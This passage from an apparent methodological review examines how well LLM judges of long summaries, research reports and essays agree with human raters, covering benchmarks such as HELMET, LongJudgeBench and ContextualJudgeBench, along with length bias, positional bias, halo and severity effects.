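A larger gap is that nobody rated the summaries as wholes. F1 gives every key point the same weight, so leaving out the end of a novel lowers the score as much as leaving out a minor character's job, though few readers would consider the two omissions equally serious. GPT-4o could agree with people on every key point, and the resulting scores could still rank the summaries differently than readers would.

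Yen and colleagues considered a human ranking of the models too expensive to obtain, so they relied on an expectation, drawn from earlier results, that larger models handle long inputs better. The judge's scores fit this expectation much better than ROUGE-L scores do. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, the judge's scores on the novels were 32.9 for GPT-4o and 15.3 for the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, while their ROUGE-L scores were 17.0 and 17.3. As GPT-4o received more of each novel, its score from the judge rose from 13.6 to 32.9, but its ROUGE-L score rose by only about one point.

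That is reasonable evidence for gaps of this size, but it cannot show whether Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 34.5, really wrote better summaries than GPT-4o. Under this approach, a metric would also look faulty if it correctly scored a small model's summaries above a large model's.

### True sentences that the reference leaves out

HELMET's precision score has the same weakness as the judge in L-Eval. A sentence counts as unsupported if the reference does not mention the sentence's major facts, even when nothing contradicts them. In the curfew example, the sentence saying that the plaintiffs called the curfews too broad and complained of insufficient notice is rejected whether or not they did so.

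This can lower a model's score substantially. If three of the four rejected sentences in the worked case are true of the novel, the summary is 90% accurate, but its precision is still 0.6. Counting those three sentences as correct would raise F1 from 0.61 to 0.74.

The kappa of 0.91 for precision doesn't rule out this problem, because it measures agreement about whether answers match the reference, not whether they match the book. The problem is also likely to grow, since, as Yan points out, comparison with a reference becomes less useful once models can write better answers than the reference.

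### Examples for the tested model

HELMET also tests how examples affect the models being evaluated, not the judge. Yen and colleagues ran 11 models with no examples and with two, and most scores were higher with two. On questions about novels, for instance, the score for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o rose from 29.8 to 48.6.

In this comparison, the examples were in the prompt of the model under test, where they mainly showed what form an answer should take. Programs, rather than an LLM judge, scored the answers in all five tasks by matching words, choices or rankings, so the results don't show whether examples improve a judge.

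### A larger, blind audit

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger check on a different type of task. The benchmark tests models on long data-analysis sessions that average 33 requests each. A request may depend on a definition from many turns earlier, or ask the model to return to a version of the analysis that it has since replaced. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judges each answer against a reference produced by working code, and accepts the answer only if every requested value is right.

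The judge's prompt consists mainly of rules. It includes a few pairs of numbers with verdicts (for example, 22245.00 and 22245 match) but no complete scored answer, so the judge is nearly zero-shot.

Three people audited 450 answers, 150 each, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample contained 90 answers from each of the five tested models. It was meant to be split equally between answers the judge had accepted and answers it had rejected, but the published counts are 229 and 221.

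| | People reject | People accept |
|---|---|---|
| Judge rejects | 212 | 9 |
| Judge accepts | 22 | 207 |

The judge and the auditors agreed on 419 answers, or 93.1%, with a kappa of 0.86. The judge was somewhat lenient, with 22 false accepts against nine false rejects.

Because the sample was balanced on the judge's verdicts, the errors need reweighting before they say anything about a model's score. People accepted 90.4% of the answers that the judge accepted and 4.1% of those it rejected. GPT-5.4 scored 43.5% on the full benchmark, so its score by human standards would be approximately:

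0.435 × 0.904 + 0.565 × 0.041 = 0.416

The same calculation barely changes DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score of 32.0%. So if the judge has equal error rates for every model, it is only slightly lenient and the ranking stays the same.

Those rates may differ between models, and Xu and colleagues do not report them separately. GPT-5.4 finished 1.9 points ahead of Claude 4.6 Sonnet. If false accepts made up five percentage points more of GPT-5.4's accepted answers than of Claude's, correcting for them would reverse the order. The audit included about 45 accepted answers per model, so a difference of that size would amount to roughly two answers and could easily go unnoticed.

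DeepSeek-V4-Pro also judged its own answers. It finished last, which is evidence against strong favouritism, and a judge has little room for favouritism when the answers are exact numbers. A breakdown by model would have tested this better.

The auditors followed the same instructions as the judge, including a rule that 0.12 is wrong when the reference is 0.125, though an analyst might well accept the rounded figure. The audit shows that DeepSeek-V4-Pro applies the rules much as people do, but it doesn't show whether those rules match what a user would count as a correct analysis.

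### The effect of seeing the verdict first

Xu and colleagues also had Codex, a coding agent running on GPT-5.5, sort the models' mistakes into categories, and they checked its work in two studies. In one, people categorised 200 mistakes without seeing Codex's choices and agreed with it on 81.5% (kappa 0.75). In the other, people saw Codex's category and evidence for 200 mistakes and judged whether the category was right. They agreed with it on 89.0% (kappa 0.87).

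The studies used different mistakes, so the comparison is not exact. But in the study where people saw the categories, the researchers deliberately included borderline cases, which should have lowered agreement. The most likely explanation is that people tend to accept a plausible verdict after reading it.

HELMET (Yen et al.) does not report whether its raters saw GPT-4o's verdicts before making their own judgments. If they did, the kappas in its human check may be too high.

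The type of answer probably also affects how closely LLM judges agree with humans. On NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels that often exceed 200,000 tokens, a GPT-4 judge agreed with human verdicts with a kappa of 0.89, according to Yan. NovelQA's questions have definite answers, as do the requests in LongDS-Bench. Judging whether a summary contains a key point leaves more room for disagreement, and the kappas for recall in HELMET were lower.

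### A perfect ranking of four systems

None of these checks compared a human ranking of models with the judge's. *EVA-Score* (2024) does make that comparison, and reports a perfect match.

EVA-Score scores long summaries against a reference. Like HELMET, it splits the texts into small facts and calculates F1, but it does more to avoid counting the same information twice. If a summary yields the facts "Mara sold the lighthouse" and "Mara sold the lighthouse in March", the method links them in a chain, so the second fact earns credit only for the date. It also adds relationships that span several sentences. A small model, Mistral 7B, then checks each new piece of information against the closest fact in the reference.

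Five graduate students provided the human scores for 50 summaries of news articles, scientific papers, government reports and books. Two scored each summary. These are some of the correlations with their scores:

| Method | Single summaries, Spearman | Systems, Spearman | Systems, Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.160 | 0.800 | 0.667 |
| GPT-4 | 0.329 | 0.600 | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.462 | 0.949 | 0.913 |
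| FineSurE | 0.548 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| EVA-Score | 0.673 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paper does not state how many systems it ranks, but the coefficients strongly suggest four. Four systems make six pairs, so without ties Kendall's tau can only take values such as 1, 0.667 and 0.333. A tie in one ranking, with the other five pairs in agreement, gives 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.913. Every system-level tau in the paper's full table fits this pattern. The paper describes these figures as averages over several datasets, but averages would be unlikely to match these values exactly in every row.

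Ranking four systems in the correct order is not very impressive. A random ranking would do so once in 24 tries, compared with once in 5,040 for the seven models in L-Eval. If all 11 methods in the full table ranked the systems at random and independently, at least one would get the order right about 37% of the time. EVA-Score also did best on single summaries, so its success is probably not just luck, but the 0.673 is still the more informative result.

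The other rows show that a ranking of only four systems reveals little about an evaluation method. FineSurE, an existing method for evaluating summaries, came second on single summaries but put two of the six pairs of systems in the wrong order. ROUGE-1 reversed only one pair, although it did far worse on single summaries. FineSurE's system-level Pearson correlation was 0.909, so some of the systems it misplaced were probably almost tied.

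The students produced the human scores by doing by hand what EVA-Score does automatically, listing facts, matching them and calculating F1. The correlation therefore shows how well the software reproduces that procedure, but it doesn't show whether readers would prefer the summaries with the highest scores.

The paper reports a Pearson correlation of 0.814 and an intraclass correlation of 0.999 for agreement between the students, which are hard to reconcile if both describe the same scores. If the Pearson figure is right, a third student's scores should correlate with the mean of two others' at about 0.85. EVA-Score's Pearson correlation with the human scores was 0.710, so it probably agrees with them noticeably less than another human rater would.

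### A judge without a human check

*AcademicEval* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports no comparison between its judge and human raters. The benchmark removes one part of a scientific paper, such as the abstract or the related work section, and asks a model to write it from the rest. A zero-shot judge, Mixtral-8x22B, then chooses between the model's version and the original based on novelty, feasibility, consistency, factuality and academic style.

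The judge sees only the two passages. Without the paper or the works it cites, it has no good way to check factuality.

The judge also strongly preferred some models' writing. It chose Llama 3 70B's related-work sections over the authors' in 91.9% of cases. The input for this task averages about 34,000 tokens, but that model's context window was only 8,000, so it worked from roughly a quarter of the material at most. Qwen 1.5 72B, with a 32,000-token window, won 91.2% of the time. The models differ in other ways, but such similar results would be surprising if the judge were measuring how well they used a long input. Perhaps polished, general academic prose was enough to win.

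Zhang and colleagues also scored the texts with BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. Its results often differed from the judge's. They regard the two as complementary, which may be right, but a disagreement can also mean that one of them is wrong. When the researchers added two example papers to the prompt for writing abstracts, Nous Hermes 2's BERTScore rose slightly, from 62.2 to 62.6, while its win rate fell from 61.1% to 41.2%. Without human ratings, we can't tell whether the abstracts got worse.

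An odd result for titles raises the same difficulty. With randomly chosen example papers, Hermes won 62.5% of the time and Mixtral-8x7B won 45.6%. With example papers by the authors' collaborators, Hermes won 45.4% and Mixtral 62.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the related papers helped Mixtral. But the two win rates nearly swapped, and neither model's BERTScore changed by more than 0.1, so a mix-up of two columns would explain the figures at least as well. A small set of human preferences could have helped show which explanation is right.

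### The cost of long examples

In AcademicEval, adding two complete papers as examples raises the input for the title task from about 10,000 tokens to 30,000. The examples did not reliably help the models. Qwen's BERTScore for abstracts, for instance, fell from 62.5 to 61.3.

Prompt length limits judges in the same way, and the problem is much worse with novels. A judge prompt containing a median-length HELMET novel and two examples, each with its own novel, would be about 462,000 tokens long. GPT-4o's limit was 128,000 tokens, too few for even one novel of that length.

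Newer models can read longer prompts, but the extra tokens cost money. Scoring 59 models' summaries of 100 novels at HELMET's five input lengths requires up to 29,500 judgments for recall alone. Including two complete novels in every prompt would add about 9.1 billion tokens, or $9,100 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. Discounts for repeated text could lower that cost considerably.

HELMET avoids most of this cost because its examples contain no source documents. The curfew example for recall consists of the key points, a summary, the reasoning and the score. It is about 400 words, or 550 tokens, long. Two such examples would add only 32 million tokens to the same 29,500 judgments and cost $32.

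Such short examples suit a judge that works from a reference, because they contain every kind of input it will receive when it scores a new summary. They are less suitable for a judge that reads the whole book. An example with a claim, a short passage and a verdict could show that judge what counts as support, but not how to find evidence scattered over several chapters.

Another option is to replace the document in an example with a placeholder. Yen and colleagues do this for the models under test, to show the form of an answer. It would be riskier in a judge's prompt, because the judge would see that the example's claim was labeled "unsupported" without seeing the text it was checked against.

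Omitting source documents from few-shot examples shortens the prompt less when the answers themselves are long. In LongJudgeBench, three scored answers of average length would still add nearly 28,000 tokens. A developer could use single passages with their verdicts instead, but a judge would not learn from these how to assess the organisation or coverage of a whole report.

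## Benchmarks that test judges on long material

The human check in HELMET covered one judge and 20 summaries. A benchmark of judges does this kind of check on a larger scale. Its developers collect a fixed set of answers with trusted labels, usually from people, and have many judges assess them. A judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the labels. Because every judge assesses the same answers, a higher score can't be due to easier material, and developers can test new judges later without paying raters again.

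A judge may struggle with a long source, a long answer or a long prompt. The prompt can be long even when the source and answer are short, because it may include a rubric, a reference, scored examples or several competing answers. Real tasks often combine these difficulties, so a low benchmark score alone doesn't show which one caused it.

### Six kinds of long answer

LongJudgeBench mainly tests the judging of long answers. Chen and colleagues built it by combining five existing datasets with one of their own, RealDeepResearch, for a total of 1,944 human-labeled instances.

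| Dataset | Answers | Median length in tokens | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Research reports | 9,605 | Mean score of three experts |
| RealDeepResearch | Research reports | 9,610 | Mean score of two annotators, or three if they disagreed strongly |
| SurGE | Surveys of computer science topics | 35,949 | Rankings by two experts |
| WritingPreferenceBench | Creative writing | 2,179 | Preference shared by at least two of three professional evaluators |
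| VerifyBench | Reasoning that ends in a checkable answer | 1,693 | Right or wrong, from at least two annotators |
| MA | Medical reviews | 4,516 | Mean preference of eight graduate students |

For every dataset except VerifyBench, accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the same order as people. A tie in the judge's scores counts as an error unless people also judged the pair a tie. Refusals and prompts that exceed the model's limit also count as errors.

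Chen and colleagues ran each judge with a plain prompt, a rubric, a reference, or both a rubric and a reference. The averages leave out creative writing, which has no suitable references. The eight judges include Qwen3-32B twice, with and without reasoning.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 58.0% | 62.1% | 67.4% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.0% | 52.5% | 47.9% | 45.5% |
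| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8% | 58.0% | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 41.7% | 47.4% | 55.5% |
| Average of all eight judges | 52.6% | 55.4% | 58.7% | 57.9% |

No setting put scored examples in the prompt, so the results show what added guidance can do but are only indirect evidence about few-shot judging.

About three-quarters of the average benefit from references, which look like the most useful addition, came from VerifyBench. In that benchmark the reference is the correct final answer, and accuracy rose from 54.9% to 81.7%. On the other tasks, references raised the average by only 1.9 percentage points.

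The benefit of rubrics was just as concentrated. Nearly all of it came from DeepResearch Bench, where average accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. Some of this improvement probably came from breaking ties. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini ordered only 38% of the pairs correctly, although its scores correlated positively with the experts' (a Kendall's tau of 0.23), which suggests that many scores were tied. With the rubric, its accuracy rose to 69%, while tau rose only to 0.28. The rubric also improved the order, since the average Spearman correlation for the eight judges rose from 0.37 to 0.49.

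### A rubric that made judges worse

SurGE shows that a rubric can help with one quality and hurt with another, even for the same documents. Each of its 41 topics has one survey written by people and three by automated systems. Experts ranked the four surveys on each topic separately for structure and for content, which covered accuracy, coverage and depth.

| Judge | Structure, plain prompt | Structure, rubric | Content, plain prompt | Content, rubric |
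|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 57.3% | 60.2% | 61.8% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 39.0% | 44.7% | 45.5% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 70.7% | 80.1% | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.8% | 27.6% | 28.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.9% | 71.5% | 32.9% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.7% | 63.4% | 78.5% | 60.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 69.1% | 72.8% | 75.2% | 65.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 64.6% | 74.4% | 70.7% | 61.8% |

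With the rubric, seven of the eight judges got better at ranking structure, but all eight got worse at ranking content. Perhaps a judge can check most of what makes a structure good against a list, while a list for content makes the judge focus on which topics a survey mentions rather than how well it treats them. The rubric also lowered all eight judges' accuracy on the medical reviews, by four points on average, though that dataset has only 90 comparisons.

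GPT-5.2's 20.3% is far worse than guessing. Its Spearman correlation with the experts was −0.34, so it tended to rank the surveys in the opposite order. It may have favored surveys the experts disliked, but a mix-up between a rank of 1, which means best, and a low score of 1 could produce the same result.

SurGE also explains why Qwen3-Max did worse with both a rubric and a reference than with a reference alone. The judge's accuracy on structure fell from 82.1% to 49.6%, while its average on everything else rose slightly, from 64.5% to 65.1%. So rubrics and references don't seem to interfere with each other in general, at least for this judge.

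### When the prompt fills up

Prompt length may have contributed to that fall. The judge receives all four surveys at once, about 115,000 tokens before any rubric or reference is added. Chen and colleagues found that prompts combining long answers with references and rubrics were especially likely to exceed a model's limit. These failures count as errors, so low accuracy can reflect either poor judgement or a failure to produce any judgement.

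A cleaner test would add irrelevant text to the prompt and leave the answers and guidance unchanged. LongJudgeBench has no such test. The fall in few-shot readability grading on longer documents is hard to interpret for the same reason.

The order of the texts in a prompt can also change a judge's preference. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two pieces of creative writing, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed its preference in 62.0% of pairs and Kimi-K2.6 in only 10.6%. Yet DeepSeek was slightly more accurate, at 58.4% against 55.9%. A judge that reverses its preference is right in one of the two orders, so each reversed pair counts as half correct. Without those pairs, DeepSeek was right about 72% of the time and Kimi about 57%. DeepSeek's remaining pairs were probably easier, but Kimi's results show that a judge can choose the same text in both orders and still often be wrong.

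### Errors inside a long answer

Chen and colleagues divided each of six datasets into four groups by answer length and found that judges' accuracy fell as answers got longer in only three datasets. This suggests that length itself may not be the main difficulty. On DeepResearch Bench, accuracy peaked in the second-shortest group, and on creative writing some judges did better with longer texts.

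Even where accuracy fell, length may not have been the cause. In SurGE, the simplest automated system wrote surveys of about 2,200 tokens, while the two more elaborate systems averaged 42,000 and 47,000. The shortest pairs therefore nearly always include a survey from the simplest system, and the longest pairs compare the two elaborate systems. The longest pairs may be harder to judge because their surveys are closer in quality.

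*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using planted errors. The researchers generated answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, then inserted a false or harmful statement into one copy and a harmless counterpart at the same point in the other. GPT-4o identified the better copy less often as the answers grew longer, and did worst when the error was in the middle. This is much stronger evidence that long answers are hard to judge, although a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than one a model makes while writing.

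In the same study, GPT-4o picked the best answer 60.9% of the time when it judged the candidates together, but only 41.1% when it scored them separately. Generative judges often gave several answers the same score, which counted as an error.

Ties are an even bigger problem in *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a benchmark for judging research agents, which search for information and write reports. It pairs an agent's original work with a copy containing one planted error, and the judge succeeds only if it gives the original a higher score. When the two versions were scored separately, the best judge succeeded on 47.5% of 200 reports. Llama 3.1 70B succeeded on none of the 140 cases with an error in the agent's reasoning. A judge that scored at random would do much better, so Llama must have given most pairs the same score. A single score for a whole report may be too coarse to reflect one bad sentence.

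A judge can also miss a more basic fault in a long report. In one LongJudgeBench case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long but had only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 out of 10, and the human score was 5.87. Chen and colleagues conclude that judges can mistake broad coverage for a useful answer. One case can't show how common this mistake is, or how much of the gap comes from the judge's usual leniency.

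### Finding the evidence in a source

Judges in LongJudgeBench usually see a report without the material behind it. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tests judges that do receive the source. Its benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, has 2,000 pairs of answers, which the judge must compare in a fixed order of priorities: whether refusing to answer was justified, then faithfulness, then completeness, then conciseness. The judge sees each pair in both orders and has to be right both times, so random guessing scores 25%.

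OpenAI's o1 was the best of 20 judges, with an average of 55.3%.

| What separates the two answers | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One wrongly refuses to answer | 96.0% | – |
| One rightly refuses to answer | 48.4% | – |
| Faithfulness | 84.4% | 59.2% |
| Completeness | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Conciseness | 15.3% | 27.0% |

When judging the conciseness of answers to questions, o1 did worse than guessing, probably because judges tend to prefer longer answers. Giving judges only the relevant criterion, instead of the full list of priorities, improved accuracy slightly. Judges also sometimes reached the correct verdict using the wrong criterion. When GPT-4o checked the explanations of six other judges, their accuracy dropped by about 20 points if verdicts also had to rest on the right criterion. That figure is approximate because GPT-4o can make mistakes when checking explanations.

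ContextualJudgeBench contains little long material. Its sources average 1,048 tokens, with a maximum near 10,000, and its answers average 107 tokens. Within that range, longer sources did little to lower accuracy when the answers were very short. On those answers, six strong judges averaged 57% accuracy with the shortest sources and 64% with sources of more than 1,000 tokens. But with those longer sources, accuracy fell from 64% for the shortest answers to 21% for the longest. Answer length may not be the only cause of this drop, because many of the longest answers probably come from the conciseness questions, where the judges did badly anyway.

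*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used much longer sources, up to 128,000 tokens. Four judges did well at lengths under 1,000 tokens, but by 4,000 tokens all four had fallen below 50% accuracy in choosing between two answers. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on a reasoning task where random guessing would have scored about 50%, so poor judgement was not always the cause. Tang and colleagues noticed that judges with long inputs often ignored the required response format, which may explain such results.

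Another weakness is that the labels came from automatic metrics. For summaries the metric was ROUGE-L, so a judge could be marked wrong for preferring a good paraphrase. The collapse at 4,000 tokens also no longer describes strong judges. GPT-5.6 did far better in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, with contexts of up to 64,000 tokens.

### The order of the documents

The order of the source documents shouldn't affect whether a summary is faithful to them. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested whether it affects GPT-4o's judgments of faithfulness. They collected eight datasets in which people had labelled summaries or their sentences as faithful or unfaithful. In five of the datasets, they rearranged the documents or sections so that the ones most similar to the summary came first, in the middle or last. The table gives balanced accuracy.

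| Dataset | Original order | Most relevant first | Most relevant in the middle | Most relevant last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv papers | 57.6% | 56.6% | 55.1% | 57.0% |
| Chemistry papers | 63.4% | 61.6% | 57.4% | 59.7% |
| PubMed papers | 80.1% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
| MultiNews | 52.2% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| DiverseSumm (news) | 57.4% | 55.0% | 55.4% | 56.5% |
| Average | 62.1% | 63.3% | 61.7% | 63.1% |

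The largest change, 7.8 points on MultiNews, is striking because those articles were in no meaningful order. But MultiNews has only 90 summaries, so part of the change may be ordinary variation between runs. Wan and colleagues conclude that the judge tends to overlook material in the middle. The averages only weakly support this, since they differ by less than two points and accuracy on PubMed rose when the relevant sections were in the middle. Individual verdicts may still have changed more than the accuracies did, because new errors can offset corrected ones.

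Wan and colleagues recommend checking each summary sentence against one document at a time and keeping the highest result. This gave 63.3% over all eight datasets, almost the same as the 64.1% for reading everything together, and the order of the documents no longer matters. The method suits news articles better than novels, because a sentence that combines events from two chapters may be fully supported by the book but fail against each chapter separately.

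### What the labels are worth

A benchmark for judges needs accurate labels, but Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LRBench and Judge-R1* that human annotators may miss subtle flaws in long chains of reasoning. Their benchmark, LRBench, contains more than 100,000 instances from medicine, law and academic review. Its labels mark violations of six principles: logical correctness, factual consistency, fairness, groundedness, helpfulness and harmlessness. Leading judges struggled to find the subtler errors. Judge-R1, which the researchers trained to search over several turns before giving a verdict, beat judges that answered in one turn.

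The argument about human annotators is plausible, but it helps only if the replacement labels are better than theirs. The abstract does not explain who or what produced the replacements. Labeling 100,000 instances at ten minutes each would take people more than 16,000 hours, so software probably did much of the work. If a language model supplied the labels, they could miss the same flaws that judges miss.

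Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors, because they then know what is wrong. In *Time to REFLECT*, two annotators confirmed that each error was present in the altered copy and absent from the original, with a kappa of 0.86. Such labels are trustworthy for the planted error, but they don't show how much that error should count against an otherwise good report.

Overall preferences are much less certain. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, paid five experts to rank research reports in groups of three, which took 45 to 50 minutes per group. The experts agreed with one another on 55.0% of preferences, and the benchmark's automatic scores matched the experts' preferences 51.6% of the time. When the researchers kept only the cases where the experts agreed, the item-level tau between the scores and the experts' rankings rose from 0.25 to 0.36,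 so some of the apparent errors came from disputed labels.

The same applies to DeepResearch Bench, where the experts agreed 68.4% of the time. In the earlier example, three people labelling claims agreed at about the same rate, 68%, and a fourth person of the same ability matched their majority 74% of the time. With a rubric, the judges in LongJudgeBench reached 69% to 72%, so they may be close to matching the labels as well as another expert would. This estimate is rough because the labels are mean scores, not majority votes.

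Judges averaged only 44.6% on RealDeepResearch, but this result needs more caution. Its annotators received about $2,260 in total for 640 reports of roughly 10,000 tokens each. At least two people scored each report, so they earned at most $1.77 per reading, compared with $40 per summary in FABLES. The mean of two annotators' scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.76, which implies about 0.61 for one annotator. The annotators scored structure, presentation and bias but were not told to check all the facts, so a judge could match their scores well and still miss false statements.

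## Tests of whether judges and human raters respond to the same qualities

A judge and human raters can agree simply because both favour longer summaries. Suppose human scores for a set of summaries correlate with length at 0.7, and a judge's scores do too. If length is all the two have in common, their scores should correlate with each other at about 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49.

A partial correlation estimates how much agreement remains once length is taken out:

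partial r = (r_HJ − r_HL × r_JL) / √((1 − r_HL²) × (1 − r_JL²))

Here r_HJ is the correlation between human and judge scores, and r_HL and r_JL are the correlations of each with length. If r_HJ is 0.55 in the example, the partial correlation is only 0.12. This correction can remove too much, because a longer summary of a novel can cover more of the plot and may be better as a result. It also adjusts only for the features researchers chose to measure.

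### What surface features can predict

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested how well surface features alone predict the labels that researchers use to validate judges. They trained simple classifiers on length, punctuation and short sequences of characters, without showing them the question. For 67.4% of MT-Bench pairs, the classifiers picked the answer that people had preferred, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

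Zero-shot GPT-4 agreed with human votes on MT-Bench 85% of the time with ties excluded, so predicting votes from surface features achieves roughly half of GPT-4's improvement over guessing. The two agreement figures may come from somewhat different votes, and short character sequences carry some content as well as style. The result doesn't show that GPT-4 relied on such features, but it makes agreement with these votes weaker evidence of good judgement than 85% suggests.

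Controlling for length is difficult. The original RewardBench was designed to keep longer answers from winning, but Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter answer was then right on 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench did better by including every answer in three styles and pairing answers across styles, which left the classifiers only 54.7% accurate.

### Edits that should and should not change a verdict

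A more direct test changes one thing in a text and checks whether the judge responds. Chen and colleagues did this for a single construct, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. An original sentence might read "The method may improve forecasts in this river basin." These edits, adapted from an example in their paper, show the idea:

| Edit | Edited sentence | Should the verdict change? |
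|---|---|---|
| New word order | In this river basin, the method may improve forecasts. | No |
| Wider scope | The method may improve forecasts in all river basins. | Yes |
| Greater strength | The method improves forecasts in this river basin. | Yes |

The test produces two measures:

invariance = share of edits that keep the claim the same after which the verdict stays the same

sensitivity = share of edits that change the claim after which the verdict changes

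Neither invariance nor sensitivity is informative alone. A judge that gives every sentence the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and a judge that changes its verdict after any edit has the reverse. Both judges are useless, but averaging the two measures would give each a score of 0.5.

Three annotators compared 478 pairs of original and edited sentences, without knowing which was which, to decide whether the edit had changed the claim. Any two annotators agreed about 85% of the time. The researchers kept 246 pairs in which a majority confirmed that the edit overstated the claim and 96 in which a majority saw no change. They then had each LLM judge give graded scores and chose a cut-off that kept its invariance at 0.90 or higher, so that erratic scoring would not be mistaken for sensitivity.

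| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity | Sensitivity to wider scope | Sensitivity to greater strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
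| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that people had confirmed. They responded to 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but to only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. Missing removed hedges could matter for novels and lawsuits, where a careless summary may state a character's suspicion or a plaintiff's allegation as fact.

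The exact figures need some caution because the models are mostly small or inexpensive, and stronger ones may well do better. The matching was also loose, with invariance ranging from 0.906 to 0.979, and a judge held to a stricter standard has less room to be sensitive. Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced its own grade for the same item only 41% of the time, so some of its responses may be due to chance, although its high invariance suggests that most were real.

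The test does not cover length, although length matters elsewhere. The annotators could not agree on whether added words left a claim unchanged, so the researchers dropped the two kinds of edit that lengthened sentences, padding and elaboration. The invariance scores therefore cover only changes in format, register and word order.

The paper's abstract describes how claims respond to prompts that demand accuracy, but according to the results section, this experiment has not been run. The researchers also predict, but have not tested, that averaging several runs would make a judge more invariant without making it more sensitive. Testing this would be useful because averaging was one of the most effective improvements in the earlier prompt experiments.

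Benchmarks with planted errors, such as *Time to REFLECT*, measure something close to sensitivity in much longer texts. Llama 3.1 70B missed every reasoning error in that benchmark, so it behaved much like the judge that never changes its verdict.

### Severity, halo and new versions

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested LLM judges of school essays using methods from examination researchers' decades of work on the faults of human markers. Twelve judges each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Each judge scored each of its essays three times.

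Judges whose scores correlate similarly with human scores can still differ widely in how severely or leniently they mark. On the 1,000-point Portuguese scale, the judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it, a spread of 219 points. Yet their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so comparing correlations would have shown almost no difference between them. On the English essays, the averages of two trained markers differed by about 1% of the scale, while the highest and lowest judge averages differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing two people with the extremes of 11 judges exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation among the judges was still eight to 15 times that implied by the human pairs.

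Eleven of the 12 judges were harsher than the human markers of the Portuguese essays, but the judges of law exams, interviews and video answers described earlier were mostly too generous. A developer therefore cannot assume that a judge that is lenient on one task will be lenient on another. Severity can also vary with quality within a task. On two of the four English essay sets, the judges were harsher on better essays. On a third they were harsher on weaker essays, and on the fourth there was no such pattern. Subtracting the same number from every score will not correct severity that varies with quality.

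Halo bears more directly on what a judge measures. It occurs when a rater's overall impression affects scores on criteria that should be scored separately, as when a marker who likes an essay's style also gives it extra credit for its argument. Sunkavalli estimated halo by removing the effects of essay quality, rater severity and the difficulty of each criterion, then checking whether the remaining errors were still correlated.

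The planned comparison suggested that judges had somewhat more halo than trained people, with an average of 0.264 against 0.148. But it compared Portuguese criteria with English ones. When judges and people scored the same traits of the same English essays, the result reversed:

| Essay set | Median for the judges | Two human markers |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

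Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved because the same human markers had much lower figures when analysed without the judges. The remedy is clearer, as scoring each criterion in a separate call cut the median halo of six inexpensive judges from 0.31 to 0.16. Lower halo may partly explain why separate prompts for each quality helped in the interview study by Huynh and colleagues. When a judge scores a summary's fluency and faithfulness in the same reply, one score could easily influence the other.

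Judges' scores also change when developers update the models. The update from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, although the previous update had raised it by 45. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored the essays 125 points higher than Nova Lite. Agreement with the human scores also shifted in four of the five comparisons, so a validation study of one version is weak evidence about the next. All the judges ran on a hosted service, and changes in its software may have contributed to these differences. The provider withdrew one model from the study's account before the English essays were scored.

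In simulations, rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

### Which summaries are hard to judge

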